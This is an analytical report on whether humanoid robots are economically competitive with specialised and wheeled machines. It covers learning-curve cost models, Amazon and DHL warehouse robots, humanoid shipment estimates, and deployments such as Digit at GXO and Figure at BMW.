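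Breakdowns and better models can also shorten a robot's useful life. If Digit lasted three years instead of five, its yearly cost would rise from $80,000 to about $109,000. In 2025, Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, suspects that this reflects earlier robots leaving service in less than five years, though Agility didn't specify in its filing which equipment it wrote down.

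### Made in millions

Supporters of humanoids can accept all of this and still argue that today's prices are temporary. A humanoid made in the millions could become cheaper than a specialised machine made in the thousands, even though it has more parts.

The usual way to estimate this is with a learning curve, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

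Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵇ, with b = −log₂(1 − r)

Here Cₙ is the cost of the nth unit and r is now the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling. Suppose the thousandth humanoid costs $150,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The millionth, about ten doublings later, costs about $16,000. If the thousandth unit of a specialised machine costs $30,000 and sales stop at 4,000, the last unit still costs about $19,000, so the humanoid is eventually cheaper.

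If the learning rate is 10%, the humanoid still costs about $52,000 and the specialised machine about $24,000. The humanoid needs a learning rate of about 18% to match the specialised machine on cost. Even at 20%, two half-speed humanoids would cost much more than one specialised machine, so the volume argument is much stronger for a factory with five small jobs than for one with a single large job.

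Agility is counting on the cost of its Digit robot falling steeply as production grows. Sankar reports that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 at launch, and that the company's target is $75,000 once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 once it builds 10,000. Between those two targets, the cost falls by about 24% with each doubling of yearly output. No US humanoid company has yet shown that it can meet these targets.

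Humanoid makers are still far from producing millions of robots. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, nearly all in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It sold about six times as many four-legged robots. Companies install more than half a million industrial robots a year, according to The Robot Report. For now, high production volume mostly benefits robot arms, which are also fairly general machines.

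Different robots can share parts, which further weakens the volume argument. If mass production of humanoids makes motors and sensors cheap, the makers of specialised machines can buy the same parts. But cheaper parts also narrow the cost gap between humanoids and simpler machines. If a powered joint costs $500, the joints in a humanoid with forty of them cost $17,000 more than those in an arm with six. At $100 per joint, the difference is only $3,400, which a buyer might be willing to pay for a robot that can do a second job.

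### Do robots get cheaper like chips?

Brooks objects that motors and structures don't fall in cost the way chips do. A transistor can shrink a thousandfold and still work, so manufacturers can keep fitting more of them onto the same piece of silicon. A motor that lifts a 20 kg box always has to supply the same force, which takes copper, magnets and steel, so it can't be made much smaller and still do its job.

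Production also has a minimum cost. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) models the cost of mass production as high at first, because of setup, and then falling towards the cost of materials. A learning curve has no such minimum, so extending it far enough predicts costs that are too low.

For humanoids, though, that minimum is probably well below current prices. A small car that weighs 1,200 kg and sells for $24,000 costs $20 a kilogram. At that rate, a 70 kg humanoid would cost $1,400. A humanoid has more motors and precision gears per kilogram than a car, so $1,400 is far too low as a forecast, but it suggests that the cost of materials won't keep the price at $100,000. Brooks is right that robot prices won't fall the way chip prices have, but robots could still become several times cheaper.

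Recent prices fit that view. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported that Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 in China from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,300) in June 2026. Another Chinese company, EngineAI, says that a general-purpose humanoid capable of practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, found that prices of high-precision parts have not fallen as much, which is roughly where Brooks would expect difficulty.

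However, a lower price doesn't always reflect a lower production cost. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* reports a gross margin of 62.9% on the company's humanoids, which means they cost Unitree about 37% of what customers paid. Unitree could cut its prices substantially without reducing that cost.

A simpler design can also save more money than a longer production run. The PR2, an earlier mobile manipulator for research, cost $400,000, according to IEEE Entrepreneurship. Stretch 4 costs less than a tenth of that, although its maker, Hello Robot, has thousands of users at most. Much of the saving presumably comes from using one light telescoping arm instead of two heavy jointed ones. The maker of a humanoid can't save money this way without giving up part of the human shape.

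### Which should come first

Some of the dispute is about which type of robot will come first. RethinkX expects humanoids first and specialised machines later. Part of its reasoning is that people specialise because retraining takes them months or years, while a software update could retrain a robot almost at once. A body that can do many jobs is therefore more useful for a robot than for a person.

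In the cost model, this amounts to claiming that setting up a humanoid for a new job will cost almost nothing. If so, the humanoid's break-even price rises from $205,000 to $255,000 for a buyer with five part-time jobs. For a buyer with only one full-time job, it stays below zero because supervision alone costs more than the specialised machine.

The alternative is to start with specialised machines and add abilities one job at a time. Goldberg favours this approach because working robots collect useful data. Moulin says most makers of purpose-built robots promise a machine will pay for itself in about five years, so buyers don't have to wait for general intelligence.

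In the model, this second order has an advantage at the start because a specialised machine has to do only one job to justify its price. Under the same assumptions, including paid setup, each part-time job a general machine can do adds $41,000 to its value, so a $200,000 humanoid has to master five to justify its price. Someone who buys one today is therefore paying mostly for jobs it may learn later.

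Someone also has to pay for the early, more expensive humanoids. Sankar calculates that the hardware for 1,000 Digits would total $150 million at the launch cost. If Agility rents them out, each takes about 21 months to earn back the cost of its parts, compared with four months at the company's lowest cost target. Investors may well fund these early robots, as they did electric cars and solar panels. But the plan fails if customers return the robots before costs have fallen.

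Many specialised machines can't become general, which is a weakness of starting with them. No software would enable a parcel sorter to cook. Arms and mobile manipulators have better prospects, and their owners could add jobs gradually and stop when another is no longer worth the expense.

Specialised machines will probably take the full-time jobs first, because those jobs recover the cost of an installation fastest. That leaves humanoids with work that is too small or changes too often to justify its own machine, for which a generalist is cheaper in the model. Small workshops and homes may have a great deal of this work, but it is spread across many buyers, and each would need the robot to do several jobs well from the start.

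Large warehouses are easier to sell to because they run long shifts and can buy many robots at once. They are the customers best able to pay for the first humanoids, but they often have the least need for them. RethinkX concedes that a robot in a flat, single-storey warehouse may already be cheaper on wheels than on legs.

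## What purpose-built and wheeled robots have done at work

Factories already use millions of robots that look nothing like people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024, and China accounted for 59% of them. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

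Service robots, most of which work outside manufacturing, are counted separately from industrial robots. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, followed by hospitality and cleaning robots. Sales of full-size humanoids were about 7,000.

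### What the counts include

ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of movement, which in practice usually means an arm. The total of 5 million therefore excludes the most specialised machines, such as dishwashers, bottling lines and conveyor belts, and many of the robots it includes could do a different job with a new tool and program. This makes it better evidence that robots can be useful without a human body than that every job needs its own machine.

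The service robot figure is one year's sales, so it isn't comparable with the 5 million robots in use. It comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the International Federation of Robotics doesn't scale it up to the whole industry. The previous year's sample had 294 suppliers, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one report with another.

A mobile manipulator can appear in both counts, because the International Federation of Robotics treats an arm on a mobile robot as a separate industrial robot. A count of sales may also miss robots that a company builds for its own warehouses, as Amazon does.

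The totals also don't show how many jobs each robot does. An arm that has welded the same seam for ten years counts the same as one that changes jobs every week.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but most of them only move things around. Thousands of them, less than 1% of the fleet, are arms that can pick up a product or a package. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, relays these figures from an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, a vice-president in Amazon's robotics business.

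Amazon's robot fleet began with Kiva, a company it bought in 2012. A Kiva robot is a low wheeled machine that slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item a customer ordered. The robot lifts the unit the same way whether it holds books or shampoo. Robots could therefore take over most of the walking, years before any could do the picking.

Amazon has since added machines for other jobs, several of which GeekWire describes.

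| Robot | Body | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Hercules | Low wheeled base | Carries whole shelving units to workers |
| Pegasus | Wheeled base with a conveyor on top | Carries packages across the warehouse |
| Proteus | Wheeled base | Moves goods on floors it shares with people |
| Robin | Arm with suction | Picks packages out of a pile |
| Sparrow | Arm | Gathers leftover stock into fewer containers |
| Vulcan | Arm with force sensors | Takes items from high and low shelf compartments |

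Amazon also changed its buildings to suit the robots. At a warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, the Robin arms worked in a fenced-off section and placed parcels on waiting Pegasus robots (Fortune, 2024). A newer site in Shreveport, Louisiana, was the first to combine eight robot systems. It has five floors, more than 3 million square feet and a storage system that holds over 30 million items, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon opens its most automated facility*.

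Amazon hopes Shreveport will cut its cost of serving customers by 25% at peak times, and says it can also install the new systems in existing buildings. But the robots also add some costs, since Shreveport needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

GeekWire reports that the number of packages Amazon ships per employee each year rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 in a decade. But Amazon also built its own delivery network in that time, so robots probably explain only part of the increase.

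The effect on injuries is mixed. 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) describes an ILR Review study that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement. The increase in minor injuries fits the division of labour, since workers who no longer walk between shelves spend more of their shift picking.

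Amazon developed its Vulcan robot partly because workers have to climb ladders to reach the highest shelf compartments, about 2.4 metres up. From January to March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempted picks, or 90.9%. But it passed about 19.4% of requests to people without trying, because its software couldn't find a way to do them. If it attempted all the others, it completed about 73% of all requests.

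When a pick fails in this kind of warehouse, another robot has to carry the whole shelving unit to a person, which adds to the traffic. Amazon still plans to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, so it evidently finds them worth having. Vulcan may also have improved since early 2025.

### Stretch and the cardboard box

Most companies can't redesign their buildings as freely as Amazon can. The logistics company DHL runs warehouses for many customers, and it wanted a robot that could unload trailers and shipping containers in its existing buildings. Unloading took up more than 10% of its labour, according to Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*. The work is heavy, and containers can be very hot or cold.

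Boston Dynamics first tried Handle, a robot that balanced on legs with wheels at the ends. After tests in DHL warehouses, the engineer Alex Perkins concluded that "a dynamically balancing robot isn't necessarily the best idea" for the job (Halsing, 2025, *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*). Stretch instead has one arm on a wheeled base the size of a pallet, and it weighs 1,300 kg, so it is unlikely to tip over.

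A worker drives Stretch into the container and starts it. The robot uses cameras to find the boxes and a suction gripper to lift them onto a telescopic conveyor, which extends as the robot moves further in. If a box falls, Stretch can pick it up. When it meets something it can't handle, such as loose products or a box that has come open, it signals for help. Once the container is empty, the robot backs out and a worker drives it to the next door.

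The building needs only small changes. Boston Dynamics' *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput* (2026) promises installation in five days or fewer within the existing layout, though the site needs a telescopic conveyor. In 2025 DHL also put a light fence around the robot to keep people away while it worked.

Stretch can unload a much more limited range of items. It handles rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps, weighing up to 23 kg and measuring between 15 and 91 cm on each side. DHL's Tim Tetzlaff gave canoes and ironing boards as examples of cargo it isn't ready for.

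*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week for customers including DHL, Gap, Maersk and Puma.

The robot's speed is less certain. Boston Dynamics quotes 600 to 800 boxes an hour, Tetzlaff said 700, and DHL Group says up to 500. Boston Dynamics unveiled a second generation in November 2026 that can unload up to 1,000 an hour, but it gave no average, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026).

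By the company's figures, Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes in more than 100,000 hours, or roughly 500 an hour. The true average is lower if the hours are well above 100,000. At 500 an hour, about 20 robots working two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, could unload all 800,000 boxes a week. The real fleet is probably larger, because robots wait between trailers, but unloading 50 million boxes doesn't necessarily require a large fleet.

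DHL helped to develop Stretch but had only 10 of them in June 2025, out of more than 7,500 robots of all kinds. Much of DHL's automation, like Amazon's, carries items for workers. DHL has thousands of wheeled robots from Locus Robotics at more than 40 sites, according to Automated Warehouse's *DHL Supply Chain completes 1B picks with Locus Robotics*.

In the same year DHL signed an agreement to deploy more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots, which it wants in place by 2030. DHL had used Stretch for about two years before deciding, so the agreement is a good sign that the robot pays for itself. Tetzlaff said a person may be faster than Stretch for the first hour but can't keep up the pace for two. But neither company has published the cost per box or how often staff have to step in.

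The second generation also shows how much ordinary engineering a useful robot needs after it works. Boston Dynamics spent about two and a half years on it and removed 81% of the internal wiring, roughly 800 metres of cable. Replacing a drive wheel module now takes about an hour instead of a day. The engineers recessed the emergency stop button and changed the panels so that falling boxes would be less likely to stop or break the robot.

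### Amazon's cancelled Blue Jay

Specialised robots fail too. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted robotic arms that could pick, store and consolidate items in one workspace. Amazon had shelved the project by January 2026. It later added a note to its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), confirming that it no longer used Blue Jay.

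Amazon's Blue Jay robot could handle about 75% of the types of item at its test site in South Carolina. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) reports that Amazon cancelled it because of its cost, complex manufacturing and difficult installation, none of which concerns how well the arms picked things up.

Blue Jay's arms hung from the ceiling, which made them harder to install. Jacobs, in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, adds that Amazon had tied the system to a type of large same-day warehouse that it is now replacing with a modular design. Amazon doesn't expect to open the first of the modular warehouses before 2027.

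This is a risk of fitting a robot closely to its surroundings, and a robot that can roll or walk into an existing room mostly avoids it. But Amazon plans to reuse some of Blue Jay's technology in a system that stands on the floor rather than switch to a humanoid. Here the software and components outlasted the body, much as supporters of shared controllers would expect.

Robots that companies drop quietly are hard to count, so Blue Jay may be less unusual than it looks. Judging specialised robots only by those that stayed in use, such as Hercules and Stretch, can overstate how often they succeed.

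### New work for existing machines

Learned control has already improved some of these machines. Amazon's Robin chooses which package to take from a pile. The largest package offers the most surface for suction and frees the most space, but it isn't always the easiest to lift. Amazon trained a model on records of real picks to predict which would succeed, and Robin's success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%, eliminating nearly a fifth of the failures.

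A newer example is the sorting of clothing returns, which often arrive crumpled and badly packed. In October 2026 the German company Sereact announced that its two-armed robots were sorting returns for the fashion retailer Zalando at warehouses in Germany and Poland. *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that the robots can grasp, identify and sort clothes they have never seen, without training for each product.

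Zalando is both an investor in Sereact and a customer, so its approval isn't fully independent. Staff still handle the exceptions, and the most useful number would be how often those occur.

At work, learned control has mostly widened the range of objects a machine can handle within one job. A robot that sorts an unfamiliar shirt, for example, is doing the same task with a new object. The best example from 2026 of a new task on unchanged hardware is still π0.7's laundry folding with UR5e arms, which was a company test, not a paying job.

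Stretch is now moving to a second job, case picking, which accounts for 15% of DHL's labour. The robot has to drive along the aisles, find the right boxes on the shelves and stack them on a pallet so that heavy ones don't crush light ones. Boston Dynamics' *Building Every Order With Power and Precision* (2026) describes a version that does this in aisles at least 3 metres wide and then tows the finished pallet away. This version weighs 200 kg more than the one that unloads containers, so some of the hardware has probably changed.

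This is roughly the path that Goldberg recommends, in which a robot pays for itself at one job and then takes on similar ones. But DHL began using Stretch commercially in 2023, and both of the robot's jobs consist of moving cardboard boxes. At that pace, it will be a long time before anyone could call Stretch general-purpose.

Software is also making it easier to add and use specialised machines in a warehouse. DHL used to write custom code for each new type of robot, which could take six to eight weeks. Its common platform can now connect them up to 12 times faster, according to IPC (2026), an association of postal operators. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that Amazon's newest mobile robot responds to conversational prompts. Neither change adds to what a machine can physically do, so a robot without arms still can't pick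 anything up.

Companies keep buying large fleets of specialised robots with their own money, which is strong evidence that these robots pay in suitable jobs but weak evidence about how to build a general-purpose robot. Amazon covers more jobs mainly by adding more kinds of robot, and people do the rest. Shreveport is perhaps the closest yet to Sabine Hauert's suggestion that many different robots could together match what a person can do, but it is an enormous building that Amazon designed for the purpose.

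The numbers aren't a fair test of humanoids either, because factories have been buying robot arms since the 1960s, while humanoids have only recently gone on sale in any quantity.

### Wheeled humanoids as the middle case

A wheeled humanoid uses less energy than a legged one and, unlike a fixed arm, can move from one bench to another.

The largest commitment so far is a May 2026 agreement between the British company Humanoid and Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts. Machine Herald's *Provenance Record* (2026) describes it as a binding deal to deploy a "four-digit fleet" of wheeled humanoids, meaning at least 1,000, in factories around the world by 2032. A binding deal is stronger evidence of demand than a pilot. But most of the work is still to come, so the deal shows what Schaeffler expects from the robots and very little about how well they perform.

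In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou that builds the legged Walker S2 and two wheeled models, the Cruzr S2 and Cruzr Y1. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports a target capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year and a planned pace of one every ten minutes. At that pace, one eight-hour shift a day would build 10,000 robots in about 208 working days. But UBTECH has tested the pace mainly in simulation, and the target capacity doesn't show how many robots customers have ordered.

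The factory also uses some of UBTECH's own robots. Wheeled Cruzr machines unload pallets, pick parts, refill bins and carry things between workstations, while automated carts and driverless forklifts still do some of the transport. The deployment is partly a showcase, but UBTECH chose wheeled robots for these jobs even though it also makes legged ones. The Cruzr robots' jobs are related but more varied than Stretch's, though UBTECH hasn't published how fast the robots work or how often they need help.

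Nobody appears to publish the wheeled share of humanoid shipments. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't divide its count of 7,000 full-size humanoids into legged and wheeled models, and UBTECH gives one capacity figure for both. If makers keep calling wheeled robots humanoids, as Brooks predicted, total humanoid sales could rise steeply without showing whether customers want legs.

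## What humanoids have done at work

Humanoid sales are growing quickly, but many of the robots dance at events or stay in laboratories. Others do paid manual work, usually a single job. The case for the humanoid as a general-purpose machine depends on robots that can do several jobs, and there is far less evidence of such robots than of shipments.

### Robots shipped

The International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 is the lowest of several estimates. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped that year, according to Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure more than twice the federation's.

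The federation's figure covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional use, not research or entertainment, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Unitree's popular G1 is about 130 cm tall, so the figure excludes it even when it is used commercially.

These rules may explain most of the difference. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that entertainment, research and training data production accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, a slightly smaller share than before. Subtracting 60% from 16,000 leaves 6,400, close to the federation's 7,000.

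Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 also vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three, from Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint and a Chinese industry alliance. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a fourth, from the market researcher IDC.

| Counter | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
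| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 (full-size, for commercial use) |
| Omdia | 2025 | Over 13,000 |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | January to June 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | January to June 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | January to June 2026 | Over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) |
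| Counterpoint | July to September 2026 | Over 16,000 |

Most of the gap between Smart Analytics Global's and Counterpoint's robot counts comes from two Chinese companies. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 robots from AGIBOT and more than 7,000 from Unitree. Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400 and 5,900, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

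China's share of the market also depends on what is counted. Koetsier's headline gives 95% and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 77.9%, both from IDC data. The higher figure is probably the share of robots made by Chinese companies, and the lower one the share that stayed in China. Smart Analytics Global makes the same distinction, with more than 97% for Chinese makers and more than 85% for Chinese customers.

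Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, and reaching that would take only about 12,000 more in the last quarter.

Counterpoint's totals include wheeled robots, among them AGIBOT's G2 and those from Galbot, one of the five largest makers in both periods.

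### Who buys them

A small share of humanoids goes to manual work. Counterpoint attributes 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors.

Other breakdowns look quite different. TechNode (2026) reports that more than 70% of the 19,100 robots Smart Analytics Global counted were for industrial and commercial uses. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Both could be nearly right if "commercial" includes renting out a robot to perform.

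The IDC and Counterpoint figures are harder to reconcile with those of Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, who attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations. Fang's estimate draws on visits to suppliers, who may know more about what their customers plan than about what the robots do now.

Most buyers seem to be choosing small, cheap machines, judging by the average price. Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026, with revenue of about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 a robot. Digit, which Agility designed for warehouse work, costs more than seven times as much.

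东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that entertainment and service uses in parks, shops and public places also accounted for most of the third-quarter increase in shipments. AGIBOT may have nearly 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year.

UBTECH's share of shipments rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. That implies it shipped about 1,000 robots in the first six months and about 3,200 in the next three months. UBTECH is well known for its factory robots, but INFOX.ru attributes the growth to a new series designed to interact with visitors.

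Performing for an audience is paid work, but it is poor evidence that a robot can load a machine. A simpler robot could not replace a humanoid performer, because visitors come to see something that looks like a person, as they did with Perew's walking figures.

Far fewer humanoids are working than have been shipped. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He told Bloomberg that the number actually working was in the low thousands and that most of the others were for entertainment.

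Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says humanoids in factories, warehouses and logistics are still mostly experiments. Counterpoint once forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027, four times their 18% share in early 2026.

### Digit at GXO

The best-documented humanoid at work is Digit, in a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO ran a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Wheeled robots bring plastic totes to Digit, which lifts them off and puts them on a conveyor. Digit has also stacked totes on the floor in another part of the building.

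Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* announced that milestone in November 2025. GXO still gave the total as "more than 100,000" eleven months later, so the current number could be much higher.

Digit's 100,000 totes average about 270 per working day between the June 2024 agreement and the announcement. Boston Dynamics' Stretch moves roughly 500 boxes an hour, so it would move that many in about half an hour. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ and Digit probably wasn't working every day.

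Agility's October slides list three robots at the site, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which compares Agility's filings with its customers' statements. Agility also reports about 98% accuracy there "while on-task", which excludes any time the robot was idle or broken.

The company says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. That total covers all customers, so it can't be used to calculate an hourly rate for the 100,000 totes.

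Accounts also differ on how many sites use Digit. Crowe reports that Agility had deployed the robot at nine customer sites by September 2026. But the company's announcement, carried by I-Connect007, refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities, so some of those robots may not have arrived. The known number of robots at each customer is small.

| Customer | Digits reported |
|---|---|
| GXO | Three |
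| Schaeffler | Three according to Schaeffler, eight according to Agility |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | Seven under contract, with three being deployed in April 2026 |
| Mercado Libre | A deal, but no published number |
| Amazon | Testing announced in 2023, but no published number |

### What customers paid and what they got back

In the first half of 2026, Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for the next version of Digit. At that price, the nine robots listed in the table at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota would have brought in about $459,000 over those six months. Either the customers pay much less for the current version, or Agility wasn't yet charging for some of the robots.

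Agility's revenue from services, including rentals, appears to be growing, since it was only $213,349 in all of 2025. But most of the company's $1.8 million in sales that year came from robots it sold outright. Sankar found that nearly two thirds of the total came from related parties, mainly an unnamed investor who bought five robots. Those sales are weaker evidence of demand than GXO's contract, because an investor has other reasons to want the company to succeed.

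GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years, according to a Forbes report that Nexithon Technologies cites. This is the most useful customer statement because Kelleher has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

Even so, Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* that GXO has ordered more. Digits are due at sites in North Carolina and Tennessee in early 2027. The order is good evidence that GXO expects the robots to be profitable, but it doesn't show that they already are.

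An outsider can't calculate when they will, because neither company publishes totes per hour, uptime (the share of scheduled time in which the robot can work) or the intervention rate. If a Digit rented for $8,500 a month and moved 100 totes an hour for 330 hours, each tote would cost about 26 cents. If the robot were available for only 80% of that time and needed five minutes of help per scheduled hour, at $30 an hour, the cost would rise to about 35 cents. A worker who costs $30 an hour would then be cheaper if they moved more than 85 totes an hour.

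Digit has done more than one task at GXO, but all of them involve moving totes, and tasks such as putting a tote on a conveyor and putting one on the floor are related by most standards. Agility argues that a general-purpose humanoid can do many unrelated tasks within the same workflow, unlike a fixed arm or a wheeled transport robot. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says more narrowly that Digit specialises in manual work that is repetitive, dirty and likely to injure people, according to *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026).

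A simpler machine could almost certainly do the main job. An arm beside the conveyor could lift each tote across, or a transport robot with powered rollers on top could roll the tote onto a conveyor at the same height. Digit's advantage is that GXO could keep its existing robots and conveyors, and move Digit to another spot without removing a fixed machine. That is useful, though a wheeled robot with two arms would offer much the same.

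### Two thousand robots, with conditions

Agility also has an order for 1,000 Digit 5s, the next version of its robot, on a three-year rental contract worth more than $300 million. The order comes from one customer, which Nexithon Technologies identifies as a related party based on the filing.

The money depends on Agility reaching certain milestones and the robots having certain features and specifications. The customer also receives warrants, rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price, and more of them take effect as more robots start work. Agility is in effect paying the customer in equity to take the robots. Sankar notes that accounting rules will require Agility to deduct the value of the warrants from its reported sales.

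Agility has built about ten Digit 5s so far. It plans to supply selected customers in the first half of 2027 and start general sales by the end of that year, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Yet an illustrative schedule in the company's filing shows about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, and most of them would presumably have to go to this one customer.

GXO's plan to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids is less firm. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the companies will begin expanded trials in 2027. If the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets, GXO intends to deploy them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. Nexithon Technologies describes the agreement as a letter of intent, so GXO could end up deploying none.

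The trials include picking products, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting, a wider range of work than Digit has done at GXO. The companies have already evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site. These tests are a useful first step, but a warehouse needs a robot that can repeat each task for months.

GXO also rents robots from Reflex Robotics that have two arms on a wheeled base, so it can compare legs with wheels in its own buildings. If GXO published the results, they would be better evidence of whether legs are useful than any manufacturer's demonstration.

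### Humanoids in car factories

Figure's longest factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its previous model, Figure 02, had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours of work spread over 11 months. The parts went into more than 30,000 cars. The robot took each part from a rack and placed it in a fixture to within 5 mm, and ordinary robot arms then welded it.

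The target was to load three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The totals average about 72 an hour, so the robot probably spent a good part of its running time waiting or stopped. The 1,250 hours equal only 25 weeks of work for one robot on the ten-hour weekday shifts that Figure describes.

Figure says the robot placed more than 99% of parts correctly per shift. The company aimed for no human interventions in a shift but didn't publish how often it met that target. Still, this data is more useful than what most humanoid makers have released.

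The robot did one job at BMW, which a simpler machine could have done. Car factories often use robot arms to load welding fixtures, though an arm may need the parts to be arranged more regularly. A humanoid that can take parts from an ordinary rack could replace some of the equipment that arranges them. It doesn't need legs for this, and the next humanoid BMW announced for a trial, Hexagon's AEON at the Leipzig plant, moves on wheels.

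UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that the company's legged Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

A robot working at half a person's speed can match that person's daily output if it works longer hours. At 40% of human productivity, a robot does as much in 20 hours as a person does in eight. But any job that must keep up with a production line would need two or three such robots. Robot arms have stacked boxes for decades, and a fixed camera can do many inspections, so doing these jobs is weak evidence that a humanoid's walking body is useful.

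According to Counterpoint, UBTECH has raised its forecast for 2026 Walker S shipments to 5,000, up from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000. The company has published very little about how many of these robots work full shifts, so the forecast is better evidence of orders than of how much work the robots do.

Xiaomi announced in March 2026 that its humanoids had worked by themselves for three hours in its electric-car factory, fitting self-tapping nuts to a large cast part of the car. They fitted the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time and kept up with the line's fastest pace of one car every 76 seconds.

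At that pace, about 142 cars would pass in three hours, and roughly 14 of them would have needed someone to correct the nuts. The trial was also short and covered only one job. A purpose-built nut feeder could probably do the same job, although Xiaomi would have to design a new one if the part changed.

Tesla has fallen the furthest short of its promises. In January 2025 Elon Musk predicted that the company would build several thousand Optimus robots that year and have them doing useful work by the end of it. A year later Optimus had done some basic tasks in Tesla's factories, but Musk told investors that it was still in research and development and that the factories weren't using it in a material way.

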